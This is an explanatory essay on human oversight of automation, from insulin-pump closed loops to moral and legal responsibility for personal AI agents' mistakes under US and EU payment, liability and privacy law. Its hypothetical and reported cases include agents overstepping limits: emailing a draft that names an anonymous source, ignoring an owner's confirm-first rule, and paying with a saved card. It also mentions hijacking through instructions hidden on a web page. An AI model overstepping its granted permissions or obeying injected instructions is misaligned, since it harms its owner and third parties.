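A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes. A control algorithm predicts the glucose level, typically half an hour ahead, and the pump gives slightly more or less insulin, or none. The algorithm then uses the next reading to correct its last decision. Most of these algorithms are formulas from control engineering, with limits on how much insulin they may deliver, and some adjust to the wearer's recent doses.

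The wearer still has a lot to do. With most systems she has to enter her meals before eating, because injected insulin works more slowly than food raises blood sugar. She also changes the sensor and the tubing, responds to alarms, and carries spare insulin in case the pump fails. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop because the machine adjusts the background insulin and the wearer enters her meals, the one large disturbance the machine can't predict.

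Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested an automated insulin system in a six-month trial of 168 people, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Time with blood sugar in the target range rose from 61% to 71% of the day with the automated system and stayed at about 59% with an ordinary pump and sensor, an adjusted difference of 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a serious episode of low blood sugar, but one person using the automated system had ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

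Handing control back to the wearer is the harder part. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump alerts the wearer and returns after a while to a rate that she and her doctor set in advance. US rules require pumps that take commands from a separate algorithm to keep treatment safe when the connection drops, and the standard example is a return to a preset rate. The first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, handed control back often, for instance when it needed a sensor check or had been delivering at its limit for too long. Many users found the alarms tiresome and stopped using the automatic mode.

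Connecting these devices to phones has added ways for them to fail. In 2024 Tandem, which makes the pump used in the 2019 trial, recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. The repeated connections drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down earlier than its owner expected. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 224 injuries and no deaths. In 2025 the agency warned that people were missing urgent glucose alarms because of their phone settings, including after software updates. An alarm on a phone is one of many alerts, and the owner may have silenced it without meaning to.

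### What a general assistant could borrow

The pump's fallback is the easiest part to copy. An assistant that loses its connection to the journalist's calendar should stop booking things and tell her, rather than continue from an old copy. For most errands, the safe state is to do nothing. For half-finished errands, such as a dental appointment cancelled but not yet rebooked, someone has to choose the safe state in advance, as the doctor does with the preset rate.

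Notices also carry over well to AI assistants, provided they lead to someone who can judge. If the assistant suspects that a letter demanding payment is a scam, it can show her the letter and the sender's details before giving its verdict, so that the verdict doesn't influence her reading as the label influenced the doctors in Avidan and colleagues' study. For anything serious, she also needs the equivalent of EQUAL's nurses, perhaps her bank's fraud line. Without that, the notice may fail as the Japanese alerts did.

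A veto window, the countdown during which an owner can cancel an action, suits far fewer of an assistant's actions than its convenience suggests. It works when silence is itself a sign of trouble, such as when an assistant messages a neighbour because an elderly owner hasn't answered or moved since morning. For emails and purchases, it protects the owner only if she happens to look at the device before the countdown ends.

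Continuous small adjustments depend most on the task being narrow. An insulin pump can adjust doses without approval because it gets a new reading every five minutes, each dose is small, and its target is a number that the wearer and her doctor agreed on. Home heating is similar. An agent that sends reminders to a client has no regular measure of the client's annoyance, so after three slightly pushy reminders it gets no signal to ease off before the fourth.

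## Judging who is morally responsible

If the journalist's agent sends a client too many pushy reminders, she may lose the client and fairly ask whose fault that is. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't blame me* that most philosophers wouldn't blame the agent, because they think moral responsibility requires abilities that adults normally have and computer systems lack. That leaves the people and companies around the agent as candidates for blame.

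Under the usual test, someone is responsible for an outcome only if she helped to cause it and understood enough about the situation to know what she was doing. An overseer rarely causes the harm directly, so for her the causal condition is control, meaning a real chance to change or prevent the outcome.

### Knowledge and control, party by party

The table applies both conditions to three acts from the journalist's week.

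| Act | Wearer | Provider | Device maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led: she picks one of four restaurants the agent found | Knows the four and chooses freely, but doesn't know what the search left out | Controls the ranking, but knows nothing about this dinner | Neither, unless a microphone fault changed her request |
| Collaborative: the agent drafts the invoice and she approves it | Knows the fee and can correct it, if she reads the draft | Controls how plainly the request shows the amount | Controls how much text fits on the watch |
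| AI-led: the agent moves her dental appointment and then tells her | Learns of it too late, so her control lay in the permission she gave earlier | Chose to let the agent do this without asking, and can find out how often it goes wrong | Controls whether the alert reaches her |

The wearer and the provider know different things. The journalist knows that she waited six weeks for her dental appointment. The provider doesn't know this, but with a million users it can count how often its agent moves an appointment that someone wanted to keep. When people blame someone for a single mistake, they usually ask what that person knew about the particular case. Responsibility for a default setting depends more on what the provider could know about how often it causes mistakes, because the company chose the setting and could estimate how many people it would hurt.

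Ignorance is a good excuse only if the person couldn't easily have avoided it. If a user approved an invoice on her watch without reading it, she didn't know the amount was wrong, but she could have looked. Her excuse is better if the watch showed only the first line, and part of the blame then falls on whoever decided that one line was enough.

Device makers mostly don't figure in judgments of responsibility when the harm comes from a decision by software on someone else's server, but they do when the harm depends on an alert, as it did for insulin users whose phone settings silenced urgent glucose alarms.

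### An email sent while she slept

Acts under standing permission are the hard case because both conditions look weakest there. Suppose the journalist has permanently allowed her agent to answer editors about work they have commissioned. At three in the morning, an editor in Sydney asks how an article is coming along. The agent replies and attaches the draft with her notes, which name a source she promised to keep anonymous. She was asleep and knew nothing about the message. The closest she came to deciding to send it was granting the permission on a set-up screen two months earlier.

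The idea that nobody may be responsible for such an act goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines. When a machine works as its maker specified, we hold the operator responsible, because she knew from the manual what it would do and so was in control of it. If it doesn't work as specified, the maker is responsible. In his example, someone who burns her house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

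A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the owner can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases in which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

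An assistant with a memory is a bit like the robot pet. If the agent had learned over two months that the journalist likes editors to get full, quick replies, then neither she nor the provider wrote the rule that led to the attachment. But the argument is weaker here than it seems, because anyone could have predicted that an agent with access to confidential notes and permission to write to outsiders would some day send the wrong file, even if nobody could have predicted this email. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a maker of adaptive elevators might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers. His claim that we can't do without learning machines is also weaker for a personal assistant, because he had in mind jobs such as traffic control and medical diagnosis, while the editor's question could have waited until morning.

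In practice, people usually blame someone even when it is unclear who is responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how they blame the nearest human, even one who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water, when it had too little. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the clogged filters that set off the accident. The press blamed human error. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misidentified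 the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish also gives a case in which the press blamed the computer instead of its operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had seen no sign that the machine was malfunctioning, and by the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the causes and found the manufacturer at fault. This is a reason to get an independent record of what an assistant did before deciding whom to blame.

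The journalist will probably get most of the blame for the three o'clock email, because it came from her address and people will first hear that she gave away a source. Matt Robb's buyer gave him a bad rating in much the same way. Elish describes who gets blamed but offers no test of whether they deserve it. The safety driver was also doing a job that other people had designed, whereas the journalist picked the assistant for her own convenience, gave it her notes and enjoyed the quick replies. She is a crumple zone, in Elish's sense, only for the blame that exceeds the control she had.

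Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave an influential account in 2018 of how much control a person needs, under the name "meaningful human control". Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) set out its two conditions in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. Under "tracing", at least one person who helped to design or operate the system must understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

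Neither condition requires anyone to be awake, so this view suits standing permission unusually well. The agent fails the tracking condition because it sent the notes even though they named a secret source, and would have sent them if they hadn't, so its behaviour didn't depend on the reason that mattered most. Baum and colleagues mention a similar fault in self-driving cars, which may brake and merge perfectly and still ignore the owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The tracing condition is harder to judge. The provider's engineers knew what the agent could attach to an email, and the journalist knew about her promise, but possibly nobody knew both.

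On this view, the agent should not have been answering editors on its own. That is a useful verdict on the set-up, but it doesn't yet identify who fell short. Baum and colleagues discuss the philosopher Veluwenkamp's worry that some moral reasons apply to everybody, so the fact that a system tracks them doesn't show who is responsible for its acts. They reply that the relevant reasons belong to people's roles. In this case, the journalist's role gives her a responsibility to keep the source's name secret that her dentist doesn't have.

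### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that there is a responsibility gap. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. A person is answerable if others can properly ask her to justify what she did, whether or not she deserves blame. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she did nothing wrong.

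Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child despite having taken every reasonable care. Kiener argues that the parents may still demand an account from the driver, and that he would wrong them if he dismissed the death as bad luck. To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from John Gardner: when we fail to do what we have reason to do, that reason still gives us reason to do the next best thing. A father who couldn't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can't undo the death, so the next best thing includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as a conclusive argument.

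Kiener then replaces the lorry with one that drives itself. Engineers wrote its algorithms, a quality team tested it, compliance officers checked it against the standards, designers decided how often it would alert the user, and the user was more or less attentive. Several of these people may have contributed to the accident and had a duty to guard against it. Kiener therefore worries that too many people are answerable, and that dealing with them all is difficult in practice.

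The journalist is answerable for the three o'clock email although she was asleep, because protecting sources is part of her job and her permission let the email go out. The provider is also answerable, because its agent sent private notes to an outsider. The maker of her phone probably isn't, since the phone played no part. The argument is weakest where it relies on the word "caused". Kiener's driver had his hands on the wheel, while the journalist only made the email possible. Someone could accept everything Kiener writes about the driver and still doubt that a tap two months earlier counts as a cause.

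Answerability can also amount to little. Kiener allows that when everyone knows the driver wasn't at fault, he need only say that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. That answer means something when a driver gives it to a child's parents, but it would mean very little if a company's support department gave it to a source who has lost her job.

Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. For Matthias, it can mean being able to explain oneself when asked or being a fair target of resentment or praise. He requires control for both, but Kiener does not require it for the first. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that writers on responsibility gaps often talk past one another because they don't state their assumptions about what responsibility is. Someone judging a real case can avoid this by asking separately who owes an explanation and who deserves blame.

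### Judging the instructions instead of the email

Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, build on his view to say what a person owes when she can't watch her agent. In their example, which is close to the journalist's, a professor leading a research group has an agent that runs continuously, sorting her mail, drafting routine replies and declining meetings. It handles dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose the benefit of having an agent. If she only looked at overall patterns now and then, she would miss things she cares about.

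Their answer is anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, she writes down what they call a normative agenda:

- what the agent is for, and what comes first when its purposes conflict
- what it may and may not do, with which data and which people
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- the situations in which it must stop and hand over to her

Afterwards, the professor reads through what the agent did and revises the agenda. This matters because some harms show up only over time. In one example, the agent has a sensible reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the meetings it declines are with students. The professor would never have agreed to that, and she wouldn't have spotted it by approving the refusals one at a time.

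Before Kiener proposed his view, the philosopher David Shoemaker argued that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that this opportunity can come either at the moment of action, when a person can notice a problem, or beforehand, when she can take precautions. The journalist was asleep at three in the morning and could not have noticed the problem then, but she had two months to take precautions. She is therefore answerable, and how much blame she deserves depends on what she did in those two months.

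If a journalist never told her agent anything about sources, although protecting them is part of her job, she was negligent and deserves blame. If she forbade it to send anything that named a source and checked its mail every week, but the software ignored the rule, the provider has to answer for the failure. The same would apply to Summer Yue's rule that her agent should confirm before acting, which the software apparently dropped from the conversation. If the journalist's rules were sensible and the agent followed them, but the editor guessed a source's name from a street mentioned in the draft, she is not at fault but still owes the source an explanation. In some cases she and the provider will both be answerable, and Baum and colleagues insist that responsibility is "not a pie", meaning that neither one's share shrinks because of the other's.

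This is the most useful of the accounts for someone setting up an assistant, because it judges her by what she can do while awake. But it asks a lot of her. Baum and colleagues accept that a system needing this much attention from an unsupported person will fail in practice, even if it is well built. They also want her to be able to state her reasons, with their exceptions, and they reject closed lists of rules. Many consumer settings don't even let her write a list. If the permission screen offers only "once" or "always", she has nowhere to write "never if it names a source", and I think the provider bears most of the responsibility for that omission.

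They also admit that an agenda and a tidy inspection schedule can satisfy a checklist without changing the agent's behaviour.

The journalist's tap on "always" may not settle whether she is responsible, though some would say it does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act. Promises work roughly like that, but a promise binds people only to what they could reasonably take it to cover. Robb's "Allow Always" for his keyboard sale shows how little a tap on a vague screen can convey, and a provider that gains from the tap shouldn't decide what it meant.

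### Feeling responsible with one option or two

People's sense of responsibility depends heavily on whether they had a choice. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. When a sound signalled that the participant had to take over, six actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI had greyed out the unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last round every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash.

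Afterwards, people with only one option felt less morally responsible than the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the outcome and known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options, so two options were enough to preserve it. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgments about the AI and its developer stayed the same across the groups, but their results show a significant difference for the AI, so only the finding about the developer is clear.

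The group with one option also made the best decisions, because the action the AI left them was correct in the first nine rounds. Cutting six options to two didn't significantly improve accuracy, so in this experiment the support helped only when it reduced the options to one.

An ordinary approval request looks a lot like the one-option group's screen, with one proposed act and a way to refuse it. Refusing did not help the drone pilots, because the drone was still in trouble, and people rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing is more useful to the journalist, because a rejected invoice stays unsent. Even so, she may feel more responsible for the result if the assistant offers her two real alternatives, such as sending the invoice now or adding the late fee first.

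Feeling responsible is poor evidence of being responsible. In the last round of the simulation, no participant could have saved the drone, yet those with several options felt more responsible than those with one. A designer could exploit this by adding a second option that makes no difference, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. The participants were also volunteers with no drone expertise and nothing real at stake.

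### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on how much a person contributes beyond what the machine suggested. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. Let X be the person's final choice and Y the system's suggestion. Her share is the uncertainty that remains about X once we know Y, divided by the uncertainty about X to begin with:

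Share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

A user's share of responsibility is 0 if she always does what the system suggests, because her choice can then be predicted exactly from the suggestion. It is 1 if her choices are unrelated to the suggestions.

Suppose the journalist's assistant suggests accepting half of her invitations and declining the other half, and she follows both kinds of suggestion equally often. She then accepts half of her invitations, so H(X) is 1 bit. If she follows 95% of the suggestions, the remaining uncertainty is −0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29 bits. If she follows 80%, it is 0.72 bits. The share rises fast because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare events, such as her departures from the suggestions.

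Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments, in which people sorted items with help from systems of differing ability. Its predictions correlated strongly with the share of responsibility people actually took and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it too little and so took on too much responsibility, which made the results worse. The lesson is that a person working with a much better system contributes little, even if she is formally in charge.

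The number measures causal contribution, and it is a bad measure of blame. Someone who ignores the assistant and tosses a coin over each invitation gets the maximum score of 1, although she has exercised no judgment. Two people who each follow 95% of the suggestions both score 0.29, even if one checks every invitation carefully and nearly always agrees, while the other taps without reading and departs from the suggestion only when her thumb slips. Someone who always does the opposite of what the assistant suggests scores 0, because her choice is perfectly predictable from the suggestion.

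The measure also works poorly for approval requests. An assistant that asks only about acts it proposes to carry out always suggests "yes", and a suggestion that never varies can't explain any of the variation in a person's answers. Someone who approves 97 requests out of 100 by habit therefore scores 1. For the email sent at night, the journalist's share is 0 because the agent's output settled what happened, and the calculation ignores the permission she gave. The measure is best kept for decisions in which the system's advice varies. There, a score near 0 is a reason to suspect that the person may not be adding much of a check, and someone should find out why.

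### Judgments with no single author

All of this assumes that we can tell the person's choice from the machine's suggestion, which gets difficult over months with an always-on assistant. Suppose the journalist's wristband has summarised six conversations with an editor, describing several as tense, and she decides to stop working for him. She may have found him difficult herself, or the summaries may have led her to see him that way. The agent never suggested dropping him, and the log will contain the six summaries but no record of a decision.

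Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, call the general problem "contribution dissolution". They write about teams that draft and plan with AI agents, but they think it starts when an individual worker no longer knows which ideas were hers. They cite research in which people often misremembered whether they or an AI had produced something, especially when each had done some of the steps. A record of who typed what doesn't solve this, because it can't show whether the worker came up with a way of framing a problem or could defend it. For a workshop, they planned to give groups a finished report, its drafts and a complete log of the agents' work, and to ask who should answer for the report if its main claim proved wrong. They expected the log to give no definitive answer. This was a prediction, so it isn't evidence that logs always fail.

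Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, thinks that asking where a judgment came from is partly a distraction. A scholar reviewing a paper may use a model's objection, provided she has assessed it, agrees with it and can defend it. If she submits an objection she can't explain, Ye calls it an "unowned judgment". Ye proposes checkpoints at important decisions, where someone must be able to say that she understands the judgment, endorses it and will answer for the consequences.

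The journalist could do this before she writes to the editor, by stating her reasons without opening the summaries. If all she can come up with is that the conversations were tense, she should listen to him once more before deciding. The check isn't foolproof, since people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do. Ye offers it as a position for discussion and hasn't tested it. A company could also misuse it by making staff sign such statements for judgments they had no time to examine, which would turn the staff into a moral crumple zone.

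Ye adds that people need to be able to admit using AI without automatically losing credit for their work. Journalists in a study of Chinese newsrooms often kept quiet about using it because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. If the journalist doesn't tell her editor that her assistant helped with an article, he can't ask her which of the assistant's judgments she has checked.

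## Who bears the loss in law

When the journalist's agent buys a concert ticket for the wrong night, she may not be to blame but still lose $80. Whether she can legally recover the money depends on whom she asks for it and how the agent paid. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules before AI agents existed, so lawyers have to argue by comparing agents with relatives, employees and ordinary software.

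### From the loss to the rule

Four steps lead from a mistake to the party that pays for it:

1. Name the loss. It may be money already spent, an order she has to honour, an injury, deleted files, private information given away, or a wasted evening.
2. Find the relationship in which the loss arose, such as wearer and bank or bystander and provider.
3. Note where the people live and how the agent paid. Debit cards, credit cards and store credit come under different rules, and so do California and France.
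4. Apply the rule, then check whether the party that loses can recover the money from someone else.

| Relationship | Typical loss | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer and bank or card issuer | A payment she didn't want | Regulation E for debit cards and transfers, Regulation Z for credit cards | Payment services law |
| Wearer and merchant | An order she has to honour | State contract law | National contract law, with 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases |
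| Wearer and provider | Whatever she can't recover elsewhere | Contract, negligence and state product liability law | Contract, and the new Product Liability Directive |
| Bystander and wearer or provider | Privacy, or an injury | State privacy and recording laws, negligence | Data protection law, and the same directive |

One mistake can involve several rows of the table. To get her money back for the ticket, the journalist would try the seller first, then her card issuer, then the provider, because a refund takes days and a lawsuit takes years. In the EU, the 14-day right to withdraw wouldn't help her, since it doesn't cover leisure events on a fixed date.

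### Debit cards and bank transfers in the United States

Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, the journalist loses at most $50 to a thief who uses her debit card if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. If she takes longer but reports it within 60 days of her statement, she loses at most $500. There is no cap on losses after those 60 days. If she disputes a payment, the bank has to prove that she authorised it.

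Most mistakes by an agent fall outside this protection. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, quotes the definition of an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. On this reading, if the journalist gives her agent a debit card and a $50 limit, and it spends $500, she owes all of it.

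Lawyers disagree about whether software fits that example. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, the question is largely settled, and whoever hands over credentials, to a human or an AI, is responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), which draws on a symposium of banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, leaves open whether authorising an agent counts as handing over a means of access. Deciding that the software isn't a "person" wouldn't help her much, because it would then be her tool, and the bank could argue that she started the transfer herself.

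She has a better case if an attacker obtained the credentials from her by fraud, because those transfers count as unauthorised. An attacker who takes over the agent with instructions hidden on a web page never obtains the credentials, so it's less clear that the fraud rule applies.

Switching the agent off in its own app doesn't notify the bank, so the user should also tell the bank in writing that the agent may no longer pay from her account. A standing permission to buy printer paper whenever it runs out doesn't give her the federal right to stop a payment with three business days' notice, because that right covers only transfers that recur at roughly regular intervals.

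Regulation E also covers only consumer accounts. If the journalist lets the agent pay from the account she uses for freelance work, state commercial law applies. Under that law, even a payment nobody authorised generally binds her if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith.

### Credit cards

The basic rule for credit cards looks similar, with liability for unauthorised use capped at $50. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority orders goods online using only her card details. But if she lets someone use the card and that person exceeds the permission she gave, she is liable for the charges until she notifies the issuer.

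Authority here includes apparent authority, which exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to think that the user has permission. State law determines when it exists. In a case on FindLaw, both sides agreed that a woman had no actual permission to use a company's American Express card, so the court had to decide whether she had apparent authority. The appeals court held that the company had created it by paying the statements in full, month after month. An owner who never reads her statements could weaken her position in the same way.

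Credit cards are still the better choice for an agent, because federal law also lets a cardholder dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The examples in the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13* include the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. She has 60 days from the statement to complain and doesn't have to contact the merchant first. She can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which can take up to two complete billing cycles.

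The right covers a seller's mistakes much better than an agent's. If the agent ordered a ticket for Thursday and the seller sent one for Friday, the journalist can dispute the charge. If the agent ordered Friday by mistake, the seller delivered what it agreed to, and her complaint is about the agent. The right also doesn't cover the quality of goods she has accepted.

A payment service between the card and the shop, such as the one Muse uses, generally leaves this right intact as long as it charges the card the full price at the time of purchase. If the agent spends a balance she topped up earlier, she loses the right. Store credit is worse still because it leaves no card charge to dispute, as with Annica Benning's bikini.

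Mondaq's alert points out that someone who simply dislikes what her agent chose has a reason to describe her complaint as a delivery problem. The merchant then usually loses the money, although it did nothing wrong.

### What Visa and Mastercard require

The card networks have started to regulate agents through their own contracts. Visa released its framework on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). A company that wants its agent to pay through Visa's system must register the agent and get Visa's approval at each stage, from testing to live use. The company stores a token instead of the real card number. The consumer normally sets up a passkey, which ties her approval to her own device. If the setup fails, the company can't create a purchase instruction for her unless Visa has approved an exception.

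According to Mondaq's alert, the provider must also enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Mastercard also requires companies to register and verify their agents before any transaction. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of the cardholder's instructions and of what the agent and the merchant then did. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), presents it as evidence for disputes.

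These rules should make it easier to establish what the user asked for, but they don't settle who pays when the agent makes a mistake. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh considers the fraud cases fairly well covered, with the issuer carrying the risk, but finds no clear answer for cases where an agent misunderstood its instructions. Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor whose customers are merchants, and so has a reason to stress merchants' potential losses, but the bankers' paper also finds the law unclear on this point.

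An agent may also bypass the card networks' programmes. Amanda Williamson of Deloitte asked Perplexity's agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova, according to the NZ Herald. The agent tried to pay with the card saved on the supermarket's site, which didn't ask for a security code. The order failed only because the card had expired. It would probably have looked to the card network like any other order from a returning customer. A Visa spokesman told the paper that storing payment details and enrolling in an AI service "may be considered consent for future purchases".

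The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will move to payment systems outside the card networks, such as cryptocurrency-based ones, where card protections may not exist. Whoever sets up an assistant should therefore let it pay only with one credit card, and not with store credit, bank transfers or any other method.

### Cover for an agent's mistakes

American Express has gone further than the rules require. Fortune (2026) reported that on 14 April 2026 the company announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered AI agents. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* apply to US cards and cover purchases that differ from an instruction the cardholder approved, if the agent sent that instruction to the company. The cardholder has to try to return the item first, where possible. The company would then cover the full amount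 and other reasonable charges.

If an agent buys a ticket for the wrong night, the mistake is easy to prove, because anyone can compare the date on the ticket with the date in the instruction. The company may refuse a claim over an instruction like "Get me a really nice jumper", because whether the jumper is nice depends on taste. An owner who wants this protection should therefore give her agent dates, sizes and prices.

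Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider currently offering such cover. But after the announcement, American Express still described the cover on its website as coming "in the future" and promised a list of registered agents later. The company also reserved the right to change the terms at any time. Cardholders would need to check that their agent is on the list before counting on a refund.

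### The EU's AI Act and a personal assistant

The AI Act's duty of human oversight is the best known in Europe, but it does little for the owner of a personal assistant. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority, must assign competent people to oversee these systems.

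Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed both. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even after those dates, most of what an assistant does, such as booking a dentist appointment, will fall outside the duty. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the regulated products. The list also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a voice. A wristband that detected resentment in a friend's tone could therefore be high-risk, while one that used only a written transcript probably wouldn't be.

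Private users also aren't deployers, because the definition, quoted by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, leaves out anyone using a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The definition of a provider has no such exception and applies even if the system is free. So if an assistant did become high-risk, its provider would have to give the wearer a way to oversee it, but the Act wouldn't require the wearer to do so. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13* reproduces the Act's acknowledgement that a system may affect people other than its deployer, and the friend at breakfast is one of them.

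The journalist is harder to classify than most owners because she is self-employed. She uses the agent privately when it plans Saturday's dinner and professionally when it bills a magazine, so she can move in and out of the definition of a deployer several times a day. This makes little difference to her duties because billing isn't high-risk. If she hired a researcher and had the agent rank the applicants, she would be a deployer of a high-risk system.

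The Act works mainly through fines and market controls and doesn't compensate anyone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Europeans seeking compensation have to rely on contract, national law and the new rules on defective products.

### Software as a defective product

The EU's Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defective product, even without proof that they were careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud, a point long disputed under the 1985 law it replaces.

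The person harmed must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also ease the burden of proof when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. No contract can exclude this liability, though a court may reduce it if the injured person was careless.

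The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover the price of an unwanted ticket or a breach of privacy on its own. If an agent in Lyon permanently deleted ten years of family photographs, its owner could claim the cost of recovering or restoring them. The journalist couldn't claim for her interview notes, because she uses them professionally, and nobody could claim for mail that can still be recovered from the trash.

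An update may change which law applies to an assistant. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects from updates it controls. If an update or continued learning substantially modifies an assistant, the recitals (the explanatory part of the directive) treat the result as newly placed on the market. An assistant launched in the autumn of 2026 could therefore come under the new law after one large update, but it is not yet clear how large a change counts as substantial.

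Open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. An owner who installs a free agent such as OpenClaw may therefore have no manufacturer to claim against, but a company that builds the same code into a product it sells is liable for it.

A European owner who loses money on a wrong purchase depends on contract and agency law. Rida explains that someone who gives an agent a mandate is bound only by acts within it, unless the merchant could reasonably believe that the agent had wider authority. For acts outside the mandate, the claim is against the company that supplied the tool. These rules are more favourable to users than the American payment rules, but when a permission is vague, it is hard to tell whether the agent exceeded it.

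### Bystanders and the household exemption

EU data protection law doesn't apply to a person who handles data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The journalist can write about her friend in a diary, and the friend gains no legal rights over the diary. A private summary of their breakfast may fall under the same exemption.

In 2003 the EU's highest court held that the exemption doesn't cover publishing information about people on an open website. In 2014, in a Czech case about a home security camera, the court held that filming part of the public footpath outside wasn't purely personal either, even though the owner wanted to protect his family. By the same reasoning, glasses that film continuously on a street should fall outside the exemption. If the journalist records an editor for work, she can't rely on it, though national exceptions for journalism may help her.

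The household exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means of recording, so a bystander may have no data protection claim against the wearer but a good claim against the provider for financial loss or distress. The court ruled in 2023 that distress needn't reach any minimum level, but the person must show she suffered it. According to Mediafax, responsibility falls on the service that processes the data, which may not be the device maker. Guido Scorza, a former member of Italy's data protection authority, would extend responsibility to makers whose designs make it too easy to invade people's privacy.

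In the United States, the wearer can face the greater legal risk. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, and a person recorded without consent can sue for $5,000 per violation.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company sued there over a mistake, for example, cannot argue that nobody decided to make it because the AI acted by itself.

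The law creates no new right to sue, so the injured person still needs a claim in negligence, contract or product liability. Defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that another party was at fault. A provider could therefore argue that the user was careless in granting a permission, as long as its defense didn't rely on the software having acted autonomously.

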